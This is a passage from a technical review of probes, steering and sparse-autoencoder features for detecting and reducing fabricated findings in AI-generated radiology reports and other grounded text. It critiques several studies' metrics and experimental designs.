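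Even Llama's result may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since the probe scores the answer before the model has written most of it. The equivalent mistake in radiology would be to pool data from a hospital where most patients are healthy with data from an intensive care unit and report a single AUROC. The endoscopy benchmark has a similar weakness because it repeats twelve questions.

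### Does the signal cause the error?

A probe can pass all of these tests and still detect something that accompanies fabrication without causing it. That may be acceptable for a warning system, but it matters more if developers want to correct errors by changing the signal. Such a probe is also harder to trust in new settings, where a signal that only accompanies fabrication is more likely to disappear than one that causes it.

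Steering directly tests whether the signal causes wrong answers. If it does, reducing it should produce fewer of them. Vankadaru and colleagues tried this on the fifth of their questions that they had kept out of training. They changed the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, the main direction of variation in the hidden states, or the difference between the average states for wrong and right answers. For comparison, they changed random neurons and unrelated directions.

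Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on the study's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not make answers more accurate. After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and collection. Each comparison used the same questions in both conditions.

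Some of these comparisons had little chance of detecting an effect. Llama gave only 89 wrong answers on PubMedQA-artificial, so about 18 would have been in the test portion. The exam collections provided hundreds of wrong answers or more per model, so their null results are stronger evidence. The failure of steering in Meditron is hard to interpret, however, because if its probe mainly recognized exam questions, there was little reason to expect changing those neurons to improve the answers. Llama is the better test of whether a real error signal can control errors, and steering did not work there either.

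In *Detection Without Correction* (April 2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues asked seven text models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions. For each model, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states for wrong and right answers and added it to the state just before the answer, at six strengths spanning both directions. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

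The probes were weak to begin with (AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73). In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector than the probe. The largest advantage was 0.101 in the detailed results but 0.157 in the abstract.

A correction rate of exactly zero is also somewhat suspicious. Roy and colleagues report the same rate when the models sampled words partly at random, which should occasionally have produced a correct answer by luck. They do not report checking whether steering changed the output at all.

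*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, on language models that reuse their layers in a loop. Steering with zero strength left the text unchanged, and stronger steering had a larger effect, which lasted about 32 tokens. None of the seven ways tested for choosing a steering direction, including using the probe's own weights, consistently improved the answers, though the tests were small.

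The citation study is a partial exception. Chen, Quan and colleagues identified between 30 and 224 neurons for each part of a reference and switched them off. The share of correct titles rose from 76.3% to 82.8%, and the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off random neurons lowered both. But each condition involved only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to roughly six references. Accuracy fell slightly on years and by six percentage points on venues.

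Making the title neurons four times as active reduced correct titles to 4.7%. It also reduced correct author lists to zero, which suggests that the change damaged the model's recall in general. If the smaller gains held up in a larger test, they would be stronger evidence of a usable control than this loss, because improving answers is much harder than making them worse.

### Why a readable signal may not be a control

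Suppose a hidden state contained just two numbers, a and b, and both tended to be high when the model fabricated. Later layers might use only b, while a probe might rely on a because it was the cleaner sign of fabrication. Adding to a would then change the probe's score but not the report.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for when a small change to a hidden state will promote a concept:

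change in the concept's probability ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × corrₚ(r, Jv)

Here v is the change to the hidden state, and J converts it into changes in the model's raw score for each token. The list r contains a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for all the rest. The symbols σₚ and corrₚ stand for the standard deviation and correlation across tokens, with each token weighted by its current probability.

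The first factor, capacity, is small if the change has little effect on later layers, as with a in the example. In the four language models that Shafran and Geva tested, the output was sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions out of several thousand.

The second factor, responsiveness, depends on how plausible the concept already is. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's tokens. Suppose a generator is about to report a pneumothorax and steering is used to make it write "no" instead. The factor is 0.4 if "no" has a probability of 0.2, but 0.01 if the probability is 0.0001, so the same change has one fortieth of the effect in the second case.

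The third factor, alignment, measures whether the change favors the right tokens. When it is negative, steering suppresses the concept it was supposed to promote. Alignment also varies with context, so a direction that works in one sentence may fail in another. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion from 24 pairs of concepts. Some concepts were present in the hidden states, but steering them had no effect because their directions did not line up with the model's output.

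Shafran and Geva used the formula to build better controls. They restricted linear probes to directions that affect the output, which improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%. Their concepts included expressions of trust and place names. Fabrication may be harder because the tokens that would correct a false statement differ between patients.

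This could also explain why Roy and colleagues corrected no wrong answers by steering. A single direction shared by wrong answers to hundreds of trivia questions cannot contain the right answer to each one. Steering along it could help only if the model already encoded the right answer but was about to output something else. Correcting a report is easier in one respect, because the generator can often fix a fabricated finding by omitting it or writing "no" in front of it. The steering tests on trivia and medical exams did not measure that kind of correction.

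Both studies also edited only a narrow part of the model. Roy and colleagues changed one layer at a single position, and Vankadaru and colleagues worked mainly at the layer where detection was best and limited the length of the answers. A later layer might restore the original signal from other positions. In the medical models, the most informative neurons differed almost completely from one position to the next, even though the overall pattern of activity remained similar. Neurons chosen at the start of an answer may therefore be the wrong ones to change a few words later. Steering several layers throughout a long report or editing dictionary features could work better.

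## Finding readable features with sparse autoencoders

A probe gives each finding a score but doesn't show what the score depends on. A sparse autoencoder breaks each hidden state into a few dictionary features, some of which people can name. If one feature represented "pleural effusion", a developer could check whether it was active for the X-ray as well as for the sentence. How well this could work depends on how many features have reliable names. Microsoft's study of MAIRA-2 measured how reliable the names were for nearly every feature in its dictionary.

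### Training a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders are based on the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than a hidden state has numbers. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) explains that a single number therefore often responds to several unrelated concepts. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across all the numbers, and only a few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn these directions from examples.

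It consists of an encoder, which turns the hidden state x into a list of activations f(x), and a decoder, which rebuilds the state from them:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the vector of one dictionary feature. If "effusion" has an activation of 3, "comparison with an earlier scan" has an activation of 2 and all other features have 0, the rebuilt state x̂ is three times the "effusion" vector plus twice the "comparison with an earlier scan" vector, plus the constant b_dec.

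In the basic version, training reduces this loss:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term of the training loss is the squared distance between the hidden state and its reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero but also shrinks those that should be large. Training needs no labels, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

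A top-k rule avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. Bouzid and colleagues used a variant, BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With 8,192 tokens in a batch and k set to 256, it keeps the 2,097,152 largest activations. A token with a lot of content can therefore have more than 256 active features, and a simple one can have fewer.

Large dictionaries also tend to split general concepts into narrow ones. Instead of one entry for effusion, there might be separate entries for small, large and left-sided effusions. The Matryoshka variant, named after Russian nesting dolls, counters this by training several dictionaries inside one another:

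L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α L_aux

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m entries alone, and the sum runs over several values of m. Early entries are used in every reconstruction, so they should learn general concepts, while later entries learn the details. The term L_aux trains entries that have stopped activating to reconstruct what the others missed.

Bouzid and colleagues accidentally reversed the order of the nested group sizes. They meant to train dictionaries of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 entries, but trained ones of 8,192, 12,288, 14,336, 15,360 and 16,384, so even the smallest had plenty of room for narrow concepts. They report that the mistake seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable, and they had not yet measured its effect on steering.

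They trained the sparse autoencoders on hidden states from layer 15 of MAIRA-2, recorded as it processed 158,555 MIMIC-CXR studies together with the radiologists' findings. They removed the fixed instructions and all but the last token of each X-ray, which reduced one example from 4,348 tokens to 176 and left 34.7 million hidden states. A dictionary 16 times the length of the hidden state gave the best reconstructions, but they chose one four times the length of the hidden state, with 16,384 entries, partly because naming every entry takes many queries to a language model.

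### Naming the features

The features in the dictionary come without descriptions, so Bouzid and colleagues used GPT-4o to write them. They gave it 50 examples for each feature, half from tokens where the feature was inactive and half from the top tenth of its activations. Each example consisted of the text up to a marked token, the next 100 characters, and the activation on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4o wrote the shortest explanation that fitted the pattern. They did not give it the X-rays, because they doubted that it could read them reliably.

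To score a name, they gave it to GPT-4o along with up to 200 new examples from other patients, and asked whether the feature would be active in each. The score is the F1 of these predictions. They treat 0.5 as the chance level, which is what random guessing gives when half the examples are active. But always answering "active" would give 0.67, so a score of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. Recall was also consistently higher than precision, which means the names tended to be too broad.

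By this measure, 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and about 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Some of the names are:

| Name, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Elevation of the hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm) | 0.97 |
| Surgical clips | 0.96 |
| "However" used to introduce a possible problem | 0.93 |
| Winding or calcified aorta | 0.89 |
| Immediate notification of findings by telephone | 0.86 |
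| Pleural effusions | 0.84 |
| Findings described without comparison with earlier images | 0.79 |
| Comparison of current and earlier images (17 features) | 0.50 |

The best feature names are often more specific than the 14 labels that CheXbert assigns, and they cover writing style as well as disease. But among the 61 features with scores above 0.85, Bouzid and colleagues counted seven apparent repetitions, including two features for atelectasis.

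A feature with a low score may still be meaningful, because GPT-4o saw only text and could not have recognized a feature that responds to something in the X-ray. Adding the radiologist's findings as a description of the image did not produce more readable features, although many examples already contained part of that text.

The features that are active most often are also poorly explained. One that was active on 99.3% of tokens scored 0.40, while the hemidiaphragm feature was active on only 159 of 500,000 tokens. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend weighting each score by how often the feature is active. Otherwise, thousands of rare, easily named features could give a dictionary a high average score even if a few unreadable features accounted for most of the reconstruction. Bouzid and colleagues found no overall correlation between how often a feature is active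 and its score. If features scoring above 0.75 are as common among the active features as in the whole dictionary, only about five of the 256 features active on a typical token score that high.

### Steering MAIRA-2

Steering is another way to check the names. If a feature represents effusion, adding its vector to the hidden states should make the generator write about effusion without changing the rest of the report.

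Bouzid and colleagues tested steering with 67 features. To look for the best case, they chose features with scores above 0.85 and added others that were active more often and had seemed easier to steer. For each feature, they added ten times its vector to the hidden state of every token in both the prompt and the report, on all 7,906 validation studies. GPT-4o compared each steered report with the original and scored changes to the target concept separately from other changes.

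The results were mostly poor. No feature changed only its target concept in more than 11.3% of reports, and about 35% of cases across all features showed no change. The effusion feature changed both the target and something else in 27.4% of reports. For at least three features, more than half of the reports changed in other ways while the target concept hardly changed. Some of the null results were unavoidable, since there is little scope to add another effusion to a report that already describes them on both sides.

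Even the successful cases are worrying, because GPT-4o scored only whether the text had changed as intended, not whether it matched the X-ray. In one example, MAIRA-2's original report stated that there was no pleural effusion. Adding the effusion feature changed this to a small left effusion, and GPT-4o gave the new report the top score for the target concept. If the original report was correct, steering had introduced a fabricated finding.

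The study's example of a clean success contains a new claim. Steering with the "without comparison" feature removed every reference to an earlier scan, but it also changed the description of the heart outline from "unchanged" to "unremarkable", which GPT-4o missed. If the patient's heart had been enlarged for years, "unchanged" would have been accurate, and the edit would have created a false normal finding. The 11.3% figure may therefore include reports with unwanted changes that GPT-4o did not detect.

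The feature for telephone notification is the clearest failure. The original report described a small effusion and a drainage catheter on the right, and stated that there was no pneumothorax. Adding the feature should have produced a sentence about a call, but the steered report didn't mention one. It instead contained a small right pneumothorax, a new effusion on the left and "tips in the esophagus". Radiologists usually telephone about urgent findings, so the feature may partly represent urgency, and GPT-4o may have named only its most visible sign. The study does not test this explanation, but the example shows that a name score of 0.86 does not guarantee that a feature controls what its name describes.

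Features that were active more often in the training data were somewhat easier to steer (rank correlation 0.40). Those that worked when added also tended to work when subtracted (0.90). Nooralahzadeh and colleagues later chose features by their measured effect on reports instead of by name.

### Features of the image

Researchers have also built dictionaries for image encoders. Abdulaal and colleagues were the first to use one to write radiology reports. Their system, SAE-Rad, starts from Rad-DINO, an encoder that summarizes a chest X-ray in one list of numbers, and rewrites the summary using a dictionary of 49,152 features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each feature based on the radiologists' reports for the images that activated that feature most. For a new X-ray, the system collects the names of the active features, and Claude turns them into a report.

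On the MIMIC-CXR test set, SAE-Rad about matched CheXagent on RadFact's combined score and did much better on CheXbert's 14 labels:

| | RadFact F1 | CheXbert F1, average over 14 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the most similar training image | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

In a small reader study, a radiologist reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports generated by SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the most-similar-image method. SAE-Rad had nearly half the rate of clinically significant errors of the other two methods.

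Readable features did not prevent unsupported findings. In three versions of SAE-Rad that received different amounts of patient history, the reference reports confirmed only 37% to 39% of the generated sentences. Some of the other sentences were true but missing from the reference, such as a mention of a dialysis catheter in one printed example. Abdulaal and colleagues describe the system as verifiably faithful to the image encoder, but this depends on the features being named accurately. Reports on X-rays with a pacemaker often mention an enlarged heart too. A feature name based on those reports could combine the two, which would lead the system to report an enlarged heart for anyone with a pacemaker.

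Two of the features were checked with an image generator trained to draw X-rays from the encoder's summary. Increasing the pacemaker feature added a pacemaker to the drawing and reducing it removed one. The cardiomegaly feature worked the same way. This is better evidence than a name score because it tests the feature directly, but two features out of 49,152 are a very small sample.

*MedSAE* (2025) applies the method to another medical image encoder, MedCLIP, and uses the medical model MedGemma to name the features. The best name, "severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema", predicted whether its feature was active with an accuracy of 0.82. Because it combines three conditions, it would be hard to use as a check on any one of them.

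In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to CT and MRI, using 909,873 images from 1,844 scans. They trained Matryoshka dictionaries on two encoders, the medical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. The nesting worked as intended. In BiomedParse's dictionary, the typical feature in the innermost group was active on about 40,000 images, compared with 1,200 in the outermost group.

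To name the features, MedGemma described 100 per encoder from images and scan details. A separate run of MedGemma then received the images with five descriptions and ranked the right one first for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's. Guessing would get 20 right. Each encoder's 100 features were those that scored best on a measure of consistency, so the results are weak evidence about the several thousand others. The concepts were also limited to categories such as body region, type of scan and imaging plane. The dataset excluded disease, so the study can't show whether features for an effusion or a fracture would be as clear.

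Wesp and colleagues also trained dictionaries on an untrained version of BiomedParse with random weights. Some of these reconstructed their input nearly as well as the dictionaries for the trained encoder, explaining up to 92% of the variation. But classifiers that used them to recognize anatomy had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for classifiers that used the trained encoders' original outputs. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains meaningful concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

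### A feature that responds to wording

Dictionary features can also help explain a specific kind of error. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied answers that flip between yes and no when someone rewords a question about the same X-ray. Its benchmark has 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings, and flip rates ranged from 3% to 37% across nine models.

They collected 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B clearly flipped its answer when a question was reworded. They then compared the model's hidden states at layer 17 for the two versions of each question, using a ready-made dictionary for Google's general-purpose Gemma models. Feature 3818, which responded to formal wording, consistently showed one of the largest differences. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" The word "evidence" did not explain the pattern, since activation was 342 for a formal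 question containing the word and 68 for a casual question that also contained it. When the feature was active, MedGemma was more likely to answer no.

To test whether the feature caused the flips, they removed its change from the hidden state of the reworded question:

x_patched = x_reworded − (f_reworded − f_original) × d

Here f is the activation of feature 3818 and d is its vector. On average, this undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no" in the model's raw scores. It reversed 23 of the 158 flips (15%), so most flips also had other causes.

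Setting the feature to zero for every question lowered the flip rate on MIMIC-CXR from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Removing random features had no effect. Rewriting every question in a standard form lowered the flip rate less, to 12.4%, but it also reduced accuracy less and requires no access to hidden states. The test covered 4,407 questions, more than the 3,266 from MIMIC-CXR in the final benchmark, so it may have included rewordings that the researchers later rejected because they changed the meaning.

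This is stronger evidence of a causal role than the MAIRA-2 steering results, but the feature concerns how a question is phrased rather than whether the answer is true. The feature makes the model less likely to answer yes, so removing it could increase fabrication. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure how false positives changed. Rewording also matters less in report writing, where the request hardly varies.

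### How a feature-based flag could work

A detector could use dictionary features to compare what a generator writes with what it represents at the image tokens. It would need one or more features that are active when the text mentions a condition, and one or more that are active when the X-ray shows it. The same features might sometimes do both. Bouzid and colleagues cite earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which some features learned from text also responded to related images.

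Take the earlier invented patient, whose X-ray shows a large left effusion, a pneumothorax and a broken rib. The activations here are invented too:

| Draft report | Activation in the text | Highest activation on the X-ray | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion | Effusion, 4.0 | 3.5 | No flag |
| Consolidation in the right lower lobe | Consolidation, 3.8 | 0 | Flag as unsupported |
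| No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax, 2.9 | 3.1 | Flag as a false denial |
| (Nothing written) | Rib fracture, 0 | 2.2 | Flag as a possible omission |

Unlike an ordinary probe, this could tell the radiologist why it had flagged a statement, and it could detect some omissions. It could also avoid the problem described earlier, in which text the model has already written changes its internal representation of the image. The X-ray comes before the report and the model attends only to earlier tokens, so the draft can't change the hidden states at the image tokens.

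MAIRA-2's published dictionary is poorly suited to this design. Its training data included only the last token of each X-ray, so at most three tokens per study, out of an average of about 219, came from images. The dictionary therefore learned almost entirely from text. Because the reports it learned from were written by radiologists, any pattern that appears only when MAIRA-2 fabricates would have been rare in the training data and would probably not have its own entry. A developer would need to train a new dictionary on all the image tokens and on generated reports.

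Even with a better dictionary, the comparison could fail in several ways. A text feature called "pleural effusion" may activate on any mention of the condition, including "no pleural effusion", so the detector would need another way to recognize denials. The detector does not flag the first statement in the table, although the effusion is large, because the features represent the condition but not its size. With a single feature for effusion, it would also miss an error about which lung is affected. If the input includes an earlier X-ray showing an effusion that has since cleared, the detector must ignore that image's tokens, or it will treat old evidence as support for a current finding.

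The image features could also be missing or misleading. A feature for pneumothorax might respond to chest drains instead. The detector can catch only mismatches between the model's image and text features. If the generator misread a skin fold as the edge of a collapsed lung, the two would match and the detector would miss the error.

No published study appears to have tested whether dictionary features can detect fabricated findings in generated clinical reports. The closest evidence comes from general text that a model writes from a source document.

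### A detector for text with a source

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector called RAGLens. It works as follows:

1. Run the source and the answer through a language model and convert the hidden states of the answer's tokens into dictionary features.
2. For each feature, keep its highest activation anywhere in the answer.
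3. Select the features that give the most information about whether an answer contains a hallucination, using labelled examples. The researchers tried between 1 and 1,024.
4. Learn a curve for each selected feature that converts its activation into a contribution to the score, and add up the contributions.

Because the score is a sum, a user can see which features raised it and at which words. In Llama 3.1, one informative feature responded to unsupported numbers and times, such as an age that the source did not give. A similar feature might detect invented measurements in a radiology report. Another Llama feature responded to important words that the source supported, and it lowered the score.

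RAGLens had the highest AUROC in all four of the main comparisons. SAPLMA is an ordinary probe on hidden states:

| Model and collection | RAGLens | Best other method | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

These results do not establish that dictionary features were the reason. RAGLens combines information from every token in the answer, but it was not compared with a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. When Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens on answers from all the models in RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.88. The hidden-state probes in *Grounding Probes* reached 0.88 to 0.89 on the same collection without a dictionary, though the two studies may have divided the data differently.

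One of RAGLens's results also weakens the case for sparsity. Its detector worked better when it used the feature values from before the encoder set the small ones to zero. On one dataset, accuracy (averaged over sound and unsupported text) was 69% with these values and 56% with the usual sparse ones. The earlier values are weighted sums of the hidden state, like the output of a linear probe. Sparsity, which is supposed to make the features readable, therefore removed some of the information that was useful for detection.

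Detectors transferred unevenly to other kinds of text. One trained on summaries had an AUROC of 0.83 on question answering but 0.64 on text written from structured data. One trained on structured data scored only 0.54 on summaries. Training on RAGTruth, which mixes several tasks, gave 0.73 to 0.80 on two other collections. A detector trained on one of those collections, AggreFact, scored 0.47 to 0.53 on RAGTruth. Readable features evidently do not make a detector general. A detector trained on chest X-ray reports might need new labels to work on CT reports.

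Xiong and colleagues also gave the detector's results to Llama 2 and prompted it to revise its answers. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 32 of the 45 original answers. The number fell to 28 when the model received only a warning, and to 25 when the warning also identified the suspicious words. The sample is small, but the difference suggests a practical use for explanations even if they do not improve detection.

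### Comparison with ordinary probes

In 2025, two research groups tested whether dictionary features make better detectors than hidden states, and both mostly found that they do not. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared linear probes on 16 or 128 selected features with five standard methods that used the hidden states directly. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page.

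Picking the best method after seeing the test results would favor the side with more attempts. The method for each task was therefore chosen using separate validation data, once from the five standard methods and once with the feature-based probes added. The feature-based probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance.

Researchers had expected sparse autoencoder features to help more when training data were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong, all of which are common in clinical work. On average, the features made no meaningful difference under any of these conditions. The features often did worse than an ordinary probe when the type of text changed. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French text. Its name did not indicate that it was limited to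 English. A feature for effusion might likewise depend on one hospital's phrasing.

The feature-based probes' advantage depended heavily on pooling, which bears directly on RAGLens. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the feature-based ones won on 2.2% of the tasks. This rose to 19.6% when they used each feature's highest activation over all tokens, as RAGLens does, while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens, through a small attention step, the figure dropped to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had therefore come from giving only the feature-based probes the whole text.

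Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a different task, detecting harmful requests even when users had disguised them. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources with new disguises. A linear probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on this new data. A single dictionary feature could not fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it was less accurate than the linear probe on the new data. Retraining the dictionary on conversations closed only about half of this gap.

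They also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions of the hidden states. These probes performed 0.04 to 0.05 worse on the new data than probes on the original states, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information. The group decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but keep them as one tool among others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that probes on the residual stream did better than dictionary features at recognizing which questions a model could answer.

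These tasks differ from finding fabrications in a report, but there is little reason to expect a better result for fabrications. The label "fabricated finding" covers invented diseases, wrong sizes and false comparisons, and a sparse autoencoder trained without labels may have no small set of features that matches this mixture. A probe is trained on the labels, so it can learn whatever combination fits them.

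Dictionary features seem useful for finding flaws in a detector's training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, mainly because the ChatGPT samples more often ended with a period. They could also find this flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens, but feature names make the search quicker.

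Features can also help check a dataset's labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that often conflicted with the labels in a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the feature was usually right when it did. On the mislabelled sentences, it was more accurate than a probe trained on the collection's labels. The dictionary was trained without those labels, so their errors could not have affected its features.

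Both uses would suit the detectors described earlier. Microsoft has published MAIRA-2's dictionary and the names of its features, so a researcher could list the features that differ most between findings labelled as fabricated and those labelled as grounded. If most of the listed features represented comparisons or words such as "however", a probe like ReXTrust trained on the same labels could be learning phrasing instead of errors. The researcher could also use the labelled findings to compare a feature-based detector fairly with an ordinary probe, giving both detectors all of a finding's tokens and using a text-only verifier as the baseline.

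## Steering the generator away from fabricated findings

Dictionary features have not made better detectors than ordinary probes, but they may be useful for steering. Steering is meant to stop the generator from writing a false statement, whereas a detector leaves it in the draft for someone to correct. The evidence so far is discouraging. Steering corrected almost no wrong answers to trivia or medical questions, and steering MAIRA-2 with well-named features often changed the wrong part of the report. In those experiments, researchers chose what to change by its name or its association with errors. A more direct approach is to test how steering with each feature changes the reports and keep the features that help.

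### Choosing features by their effect on errors

In May 2026, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this for three chest X-ray report generators: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. For RadVLM, the procedure was:

1. Generate reports on 3,000 training X-rays and save the hidden state of every token.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on each of ten layers. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 are active on a token. Only four of the 36 layers (8, 16, 20 and 24) are used for steering.
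3. In each of these four layers, shortlist about 500 features whose average activation differs most between the reports with the most errors and those with the fewest.
4. Switch off one shortlisted feature at a time, generate reports on 100 validation X-rays, and count the errors with GREEN.

The effect of feature j on errors of type t is the average change per report:

Δₜ(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ [errorsₜ(report i with j switched off) − errorsₜ(original report i)]

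The four error types are false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. Features with a negative Δ were contributing to the error and go on a list to suppress, while those with a positive Δ were preventing it and go on a list to boost.

During generation, the autoencoder converts each hidden state h into feature activations z, which the method edits:

- z′ⱼ = 0 if feature j is on the suppress list
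- z′ⱼ = 2zⱼ if it is on the boost list
- z′ⱼ = zⱼ otherwise

Converting z′ back into a hidden state and using the result directly would add the autoencoder's reconstruction error to every token. The method therefore adds only the difference that the edits make:

δ = decode(z′) − decode(z)

h′ = h + αδ

The reconstruction error is the same in both terms of δ, so it cancels. The strength α was 0.2 for RadVLM and 0.5 for the other two models. At 0.2, the edits are milder than "switching off" and "doubling" suggest. A suppressed feature with an activation of 3 still contributes 2.4 times its vector to the hidden state, and a boosted one contributes 3.6 times its vector.

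Testing each feature is clearly better than trusting its name, but 100 reports is a small sample for comparing 500 features. If switching off an irrelevant feature randomly raised or lowered the number of false findings in each report by about one, the average change over 100 reports would vary by about 0.1. The largest of 500 such averages would then be about 0.3 by luck alone, which is about the size of the strongest effect on false findings at layer 16 (0.30).

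The results at layer 24 are also suspicious, because switching off 494 of the 500 shortlisted features increased false findings. It is unlikely that nearly every shortlisted feature prevents fabrication. More probably, almost any disturbance to that layer causes false findings, or the original reports happened to contain unusually few. Steering with randomly chosen features would help settle this, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues do not report such a test.

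### Higher scores and more fabricated findings

Steering raised the GREEN score of all three models on the MIMIC-CXR test set, which has 3,314 X-rays:

| Model | GREEN | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 21.0 | 47.7 → 50.3 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 → 31.4 | 16.8 → 19.4 | 53.3 → 52.6 |
| CheXOne | 22.3 → 24.9 | 18.9 → 20.2 | 35.5 → 38.7 |

The gains in GREEN are statistically significant. However, the counts of clinically significant errors for RadVLM give a different picture. The table also includes its results on IU-Xray, a second collection that played no part in choosing the features:

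| Type of error | MIMIC-CXR | Change | IU-Xray | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 → 6,417 | +1,112 | 2,140 → 2,363 | +223 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 → 7,234 | −654 | 6,498 → 5,648 | −850 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 → 1,208 | +168 | 203 → 279 | +76 |
| Wrong severity | 881 → 953 | +72 | 310 → 245 | −65 |
| False comparison | 194 → 136 | −58 | 299 → 221 | −78 |
| Missing comparison | 71 → 66 | −5 | 115 → 96 | −19 |
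| Total | 15,379 → 16,014 | +635 | 9,565 → 8,852 | −713 |

On MIMIC-CXR, steering increased RadVLM's false findings by 21%, from about 1.6 to 1.9 per report, and its total significant errors by 4%. Some of the additional findings may be on the X-ray and counted as false only because the reference report omits them, but nothing in the study suggests that this accounts for the whole increase.

GREEN can still rise because it is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. Recovering a missing finding adds one to the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged, while a new false finding adds one to the denominator alone.

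The GREEN score therefore rises as long as steering adds fewer than 1/GREEN false findings for each missing finding it recovers. For a report that scores 0.277, RadVLM's original average, the limit is 3.6. Steering added about 1.7 false findings per recovered finding, well below that limit.

The study gives counts by type of error only for RadVLM. LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne had larger gains in GREEN, but these could hide the same exchange of one type of error for another.

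### Fuller reports or more fabrication?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report the increase and describe it as a side effect of more complete reporting. One of their three arguments is that several other metrics improved along with GREEN, which would be unlikely if the model were adding unrelated false findings. However, they acknowledge in their appendix that RadGraph-F1 and RadCliQ also reward recovering a finding more than avoiding a false one, so gains on these metrics are weak evidence that the more complete reports justify the added false findings.

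They also attribute much of the increase to stock phrases and repetition. One boosted feature, number 15810, was most active where RadVLM repeated itself, for example by writing "There is a prosthetic aortic valve" several times in a row. But it was active in only 43 of 9,951 validation reports, which would be about 14 of the 3,314 test reports. A feature this rare seems unlikely to explain 1,112 extra false findings. Two other features respond to standard wording about normal anatomy, and boosting them could plausibly make reports longer, but the additional statements could still be harmful.

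In the study's own IU-Xray examples, steering improved some reports and added errors to others. In one patient, it removed a false report of an enlarged heart. In another, it recovered a dialysis catheter that the original draft had omitted. But in a patient whose heart was slightly large, it added a compressed vertebra that was not in the reference report. In a normal study with a catheter, which the original draft had reported correctly, steering added a pleural effusion and atelectasis, and the GREEN score fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The errors in these last two cases are ordinary fabrications rather than repetition.

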